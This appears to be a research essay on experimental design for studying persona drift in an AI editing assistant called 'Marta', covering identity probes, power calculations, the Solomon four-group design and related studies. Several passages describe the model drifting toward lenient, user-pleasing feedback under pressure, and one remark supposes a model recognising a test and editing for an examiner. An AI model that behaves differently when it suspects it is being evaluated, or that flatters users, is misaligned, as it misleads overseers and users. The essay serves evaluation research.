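The judges should see only the paragraph and Marta's edit of it, because a judge who has just read "I'd rather annoy you than let a bad one through" may find the edit stricter than it is. If Marta writes "as I said earlier", the researchers need to remove the phrase before the judges see the edit. They also need to script the user's messages after turn 15, so the user can't react to Marta's answer.

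"Okay" is an odd reply to "What matters most to you?", and a model might take it as a sign that Marta has become evasive. That would lower the third figure and make her real answer seem to have a larger effect than it did. To check, the researchers could remove the need for a separate reply by putting the question and the next paragraph in one message: "What matters most to you? Never mind, here's the next one."

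### What a contrary answer would do

In the fifth version, the researchers write Marta's answer for her: "That people leave feeling good about their writing." If self-descriptions pull conduct towards what they describe, the other results predict what should happen. Marta's own answer describes a persona she would keep 100% of the time, and it raised the rate from 65% to 72%. The strength of the pull, w, therefore satisfies

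65(1 − w) + 100w = 72

which gives w = 0.2. A contrary answer describes a persona that fits 0% of the time, so the same pull would lower the rate to 0.8 × 65 = 52%.

Anchoring predicts that fall. Re-grounding predicts the same fall if it works through the answer, but a rate of about 65% if it works by making the model consult its system message again. Displacement also predicts about 65%, because the disturbance comes from the question. The researchers could separate these last two explanations by removing Marta's description from the system message and repeating the neutral and identity questions. Any benefit from consulting the description should disappear, but a disturbance from the question could remain.

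The contrary answer might also have almost no effect while Marta's own answer still helps. This could happen if a model follows a self-description only when it agrees with the system message. That is plausible for recent models, since GPT-5.4 rarely adopted the positions that Wang and Koch falsely attributed to it. The researchers should also script an answer that agrees with Marta's persona. Otherwise, a difference between the effects of her own answer and the contrary one might arise because the model wrote one and the researchers wrote the other.

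With an open-weight model, researchers can stop the model from using part of a conversation without changing the text. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes this method in conversations about tasks. When the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the words that had introduced a needed detail, the accuracy of eight models fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking equally long passages elsewhere changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Blocking Marta's answer would test whether her editing depends on it. The effect would probably be smaller, because editing a paragraph doesn't require a statement about values in the way those tasks required the blocked details.

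### How many conversations the comparison needs

Results vary by chance, so the smaller the effect, the more conversations the researchers need. For two independent groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four experiments in five would detect a real difference of the expected size.

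| Comparison | Rates | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe against no probe | 72% and 60% | About 240 |
| Marta's answer against "Okay" | 72% and 65% | About 690 |
| Neutral question against no probe | 63% and 60% | About 4,100 |
| Identity question against neutral question | 65% and 63% | About 9,000 |

An experiment with 240 conversations per group could show that the probe had an effect but would usually fail to show which part of the probe caused it. Finding no significant difference between the neutral and identity questions would be very weak evidence that the topic doesn't matter.

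Because the five copies share a starting conversation, researchers can compare them as a matched set, which usually requires fewer conversations than the formula gives. Each set needs a different starting conversation, because running one job applicant's conversation 240 times would give a precise answer about that applicant and little information about anyone else. Researchers also can't count several replies from one conversation as separate conversations, because a strict edit at turn 16 makes another at turn 17 more likely.

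A test of re-grounding needs a model that drifts, because a probe can't restore a persona that hasn't drifted. In an extension from September 2026, Ding and colleagues found a drift of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 during coding sessions, on their scale from 0 to 3, and almost none in GPT-6. Testing GPT-6 in those sessions would therefore probably find no re-grounding, even if the effect is real.

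### A probe before the pressure

The five versions test a probe that comes after drift. Many studies also ask an early question to establish a starting point, and that question could change how the model responds afterward. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a four-group design to detect this problem in people. It randomly assigns participants to take a test beforehand or not, and separately to receive a treatment or not. Everyone takes the final test.

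For Marta, the early test is a probe at turn 5, and the treatment is ten turns with a discouraged user who keeps mentioning rejections. The other conversations have ten turns with a cheerful user. At the end, the user pastes in a text with 100 planted faults, and the score is the number that Marta names. Suppose these are the averages:

| | Discouraged user | Cheerful user | Cost of the pressure |
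|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at turn 5 | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| No probe | 58 | 80 | 22 |

A researcher who put the early probe in every conversation would find that pressure lowers the score by 12 points. In conversations where users never ask Marta about herself, pressure lowers it by 22 points, so the study would understate drift in those conversations by 10 points. The probe raises the score by only 2 points with a cheerful user but by 12 under pressure, so a researcher who tested it only in calm conversations would conclude that it was nearly harmless.

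Detecting a difference between two differences takes more data than detecting a single difference, because chance affects four averages instead of two. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires about 63 conversations in each. Detecting the 10-point gap between differences of 12 and 22 requires about 126 conversations in each of four groups. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), thought that the extra information might not justify more than twice the effort. Effort is a smaller obstacle with language models, since additional groups need only more computing time.

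The original reason for the compromise doesn't apply to language models either. Researchers can't measure a person's starting score without exposing that person to the test, so Solomon's untested groups have none. In the Marta example, researchers can copy the conversation at turn 5 in all four groups, ask the probe question in the copy, and discard it. They can then keep a probe in the actual conversation in only two of the groups.

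The four groups would show that a probe changes the effect of pressure, but not why. Marta might be sticking to her answer, or she might have recognized a test and started to edit for an examiner. Researchers could find out which by adding groups with a neutral question or a contrary answer at turn 5.

Studies of people give little guidance on what to expect. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found only ten suitable four-group studies of behavior outside the laboratory. One tested whether health education increased cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women. Among women interviewed beforehand, 71% of those who received the education reported being screened, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Among women who weren't interviewed, the figures were 76% and 63%. The education therefore appeared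 to add 6 percentage points after an interview and 13 without one, although the difference between those effects could be due to chance.

A Norwegian study of sex education found the opposite pattern. After six months, the rate of condom use was 19 points higher among trained students than untrained ones if they had filled in a questionnaire first, but 9 points lower if they hadn't. The researchers suggested that the questionnaire had given students a chance to reflect. However, the trained group without a questionnaire had only 49 students, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether early assessments bias trials.

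Retained probes could also hide the benefit of a treatment. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a plan for guidance on medical trials, gives the example of pedometers in a study of physical activity. Wearing a pedometer can itself make people walk more, so if both groups wear one, the treatment looks less effective than it is. Similarly, if a researcher tests a reminder meant to prevent drift and asks Marta about her values in both groups, the questions may themselves prevent some of the drift that the reminder would have prevented.

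### More probes, and longer waits

Researchers could test whether the effects of identity questions accumulate by asking zero, one, two, four or eight of them in a conversation. Every conversation should have eight interruptions, with neutral questions in the remaining places, and the last identity question should always come at the same turn. Otherwise, conversations with more identity questions would also have more interruptions, and the last identity question would usually be more recent.

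If each answer strengthens the effect, Marta's editing should fit her persona more often as the number of questions rises. If only the latest answer matters, one question should have as much effect as eight. A steady rise would not prove anchoring, though, because eight questions about values also look more like a test than one does. Including eight answers that contradict the persona in some conversations would help separate these explanations, because the model would have similar reason to suspect a test, but anchoring would make Marta's editing fit her persona less often.

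To find out how long an effect lasts, the user could paste in paragraphs of equal difficulty 1, 5 and 20 turns after the probe. If displacement resembles the shifts in *The Assistant Axis*, it should mostly disappear once the user returns to ordinary work. Re-grounding might last a few turns, as the effect of the reminders did in the study by Leins and colleagues. Anchoring could last all 20, because the answer is still in the transcript. An effect seen only one turn after the probe would count against lasting anchoring, but other tests would be needed to separate re-grounding from displacement.

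The probe might affect turn 20 indirectly. Marta's answer could make her next edit stricter, and that edit could influence the following ones. Researchers could delete the probe and answer just before turn 20 in half of the conversations, while keeping all the edits. Whatever part of the effect disappears depended on that text, and the rest came through the edits.

Experiments should delete the exchange about identity or values instead of telling the model to ignore it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on two sets of factual questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set, with a user repeatedly pressing the models to accept wrong answers. Telling the models to disregard the pressure, or having the user retract it, restored their original behavior in only two or three combinations. Removing the entire exchange worked in all 14, which is unsurprising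 because nothing was left to influence the models. In a narrower test, removing some of the pressure helped, but full recovery required removing all of it.

### The closest existing experiments

No published experiment seems to have used the five-way comparison or Solomon's design to test how questions about a model's identity or values affect its later conduct. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) come closest in *When AI Takes the Couch*, revised in July 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to act as therapy clients and answer open questions about their past, relationships, failures and future. The models often described their training as a painful childhood and safety rules as punishment. The outcome was how many of 11 such themes appeared in each answer, scored without knowledge of the experimental condition.

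One experiment had 200 sessions. In half of them, every question and answer stayed in the conversation, while in the other half each question went to a fresh chat. The researchers also varied whether the questioner was a therapist or an ordinary interviewer, and whether the tone was warm or neutral, with 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations.

Over whole sessions, keeping the history made a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), compared with 0.50 for calling the session a therapy session. But the history did affect how the answers changed from question to question. Both kinds of session began with an average of 2.33 themes per answer, as expected when neither had any history yet. The average then rose by 0.044 per question when the history was kept and fell by 0.037 per question across the fresh chats, so the gap grew by about 0.8 themes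 over ten questions.

The questions briefly changed the subject before the eleventh. Answers to the eleventh question in fresh chats contained 75% as many themes as answers given with the history. The difference was nearly a standard deviation for ChatGPT and Grok, but small and uncertain for Gemini, which used many of the themes either way. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the history strengthens a pattern the models already have. Their data support this and are good evidence that earlier self-descriptions can build up in later ones.

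The experiment can't show which part of the conversation history mattered, because the questions, the models' answers and the therapist's sympathetic replies all stayed in it together. It also measured only what the models said about themselves. It included no ordinary task afterward, such as editing a paragraph, so the results don't show whether a model becomes more apologetic in such tasks after describing its shame over ten questions.

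In another experiment, with 25 sessions per condition, the therapist intervened after the fifth question. When the therapist contradicted the model's emotional story and gave a technical account, the themes didn't decline. This resembles the contrary answer in Marta's fifth version, but the therapist supplied the words, so the model had no contrary statement of its own to follow. The correction also mentioned punishment and training, which, as the researchers note, may have brought the themes up again. When the therapist instead told the model not to treat its earlier descriptions as memories and to answer afresh, the number of themes fell by 0.67 per answer. Much of that drop came from Gemini, and whole-session totals weren't clearly different from those without an intervention.

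*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, showing each item either alone or with all earlier items and answers. It ran each version three times and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. When the answer options were worded differently in each run, GPT-3.5-Turbo's three scores matched on 12% of items shown alone and 70% of items shown with the history. With fixed wording, the history raised the match rate only from 87% to 92%.

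The history also shifted the personality scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo substantially, so more consistent answers were not necessarily closer to those the models gave without the history. Sandhan and colleagues think the earlier answers serve as examples of how to respond. If so, a model could become more consistent by settling into a habit, such as choosing moderate options, without holding to any view of its personality. These models are old and the study again measured only answers, but the result is another reason to distrust consistency in a series of retained probes.

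### Reading data from retained probes

In a study with retained probes, earlier questions cannot affect a conversation's first answer or the model's behavior before it. If researchers randomly chose when to begin asking, they can compare first answers from turn 5 in some conversations with first answers from turn 15 in others. None of these first answers can copy an earlier one. Panel surveys use fresh samples for the same purpose. A question could still disturb the state it asks about, but it would do so at both turns.

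*PTCBENCH* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a personality questionnaire before and after a scenario such as losing a job, and keeps a history of the conversation. If the first answers remain in that history, the change in scores combines the effect of the scenario with the effect of having answered before. Without a comparison conversation that skips the first questionnaire, a researcher can't tell whether the change overstates or understates the scenario's effect.

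Giving two models the same probes lets a researcher compare how much their answers change under repeated questioning. This doesn't establish which model's persona is less stable when nobody asks, because the probes may affect one model more than the other, as the history did with ChatGPT and Gemini.

Marta's actual editing supports a firmer conclusion. If it became less strict despite the three answers about clean sentences in the transcript, those answers were not enough to prevent drift, though they may have slowed it, sped it up or had no effect. If her editing stayed strict, we can't tell from the data whether it would have done so without them.

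Researchers can often learn more from saved transcripts without running new conversations. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) used private questions to track what models believed during group discussions. To check the results, the researchers rebuilt the inputs for a sample of those questions from saved logs and asked the questions again with different instructions. When they asked for the model's own belief, 86.4% of the originally false answers were still false.

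The same approach can test a probe that stays in the conversation. A researcher can cut a transcript off just before Marta's next edit, generate that edit many times with the probe in place, and do the same with the probe and its answer removed. The difference estimates the probe's effect on that edit. The method works best right after the first probe, because by turn 20 Marta's edits and the user's messages may already reflect her answer. It also requires the model that produced the original conversation, which its developer may have withdrawn.
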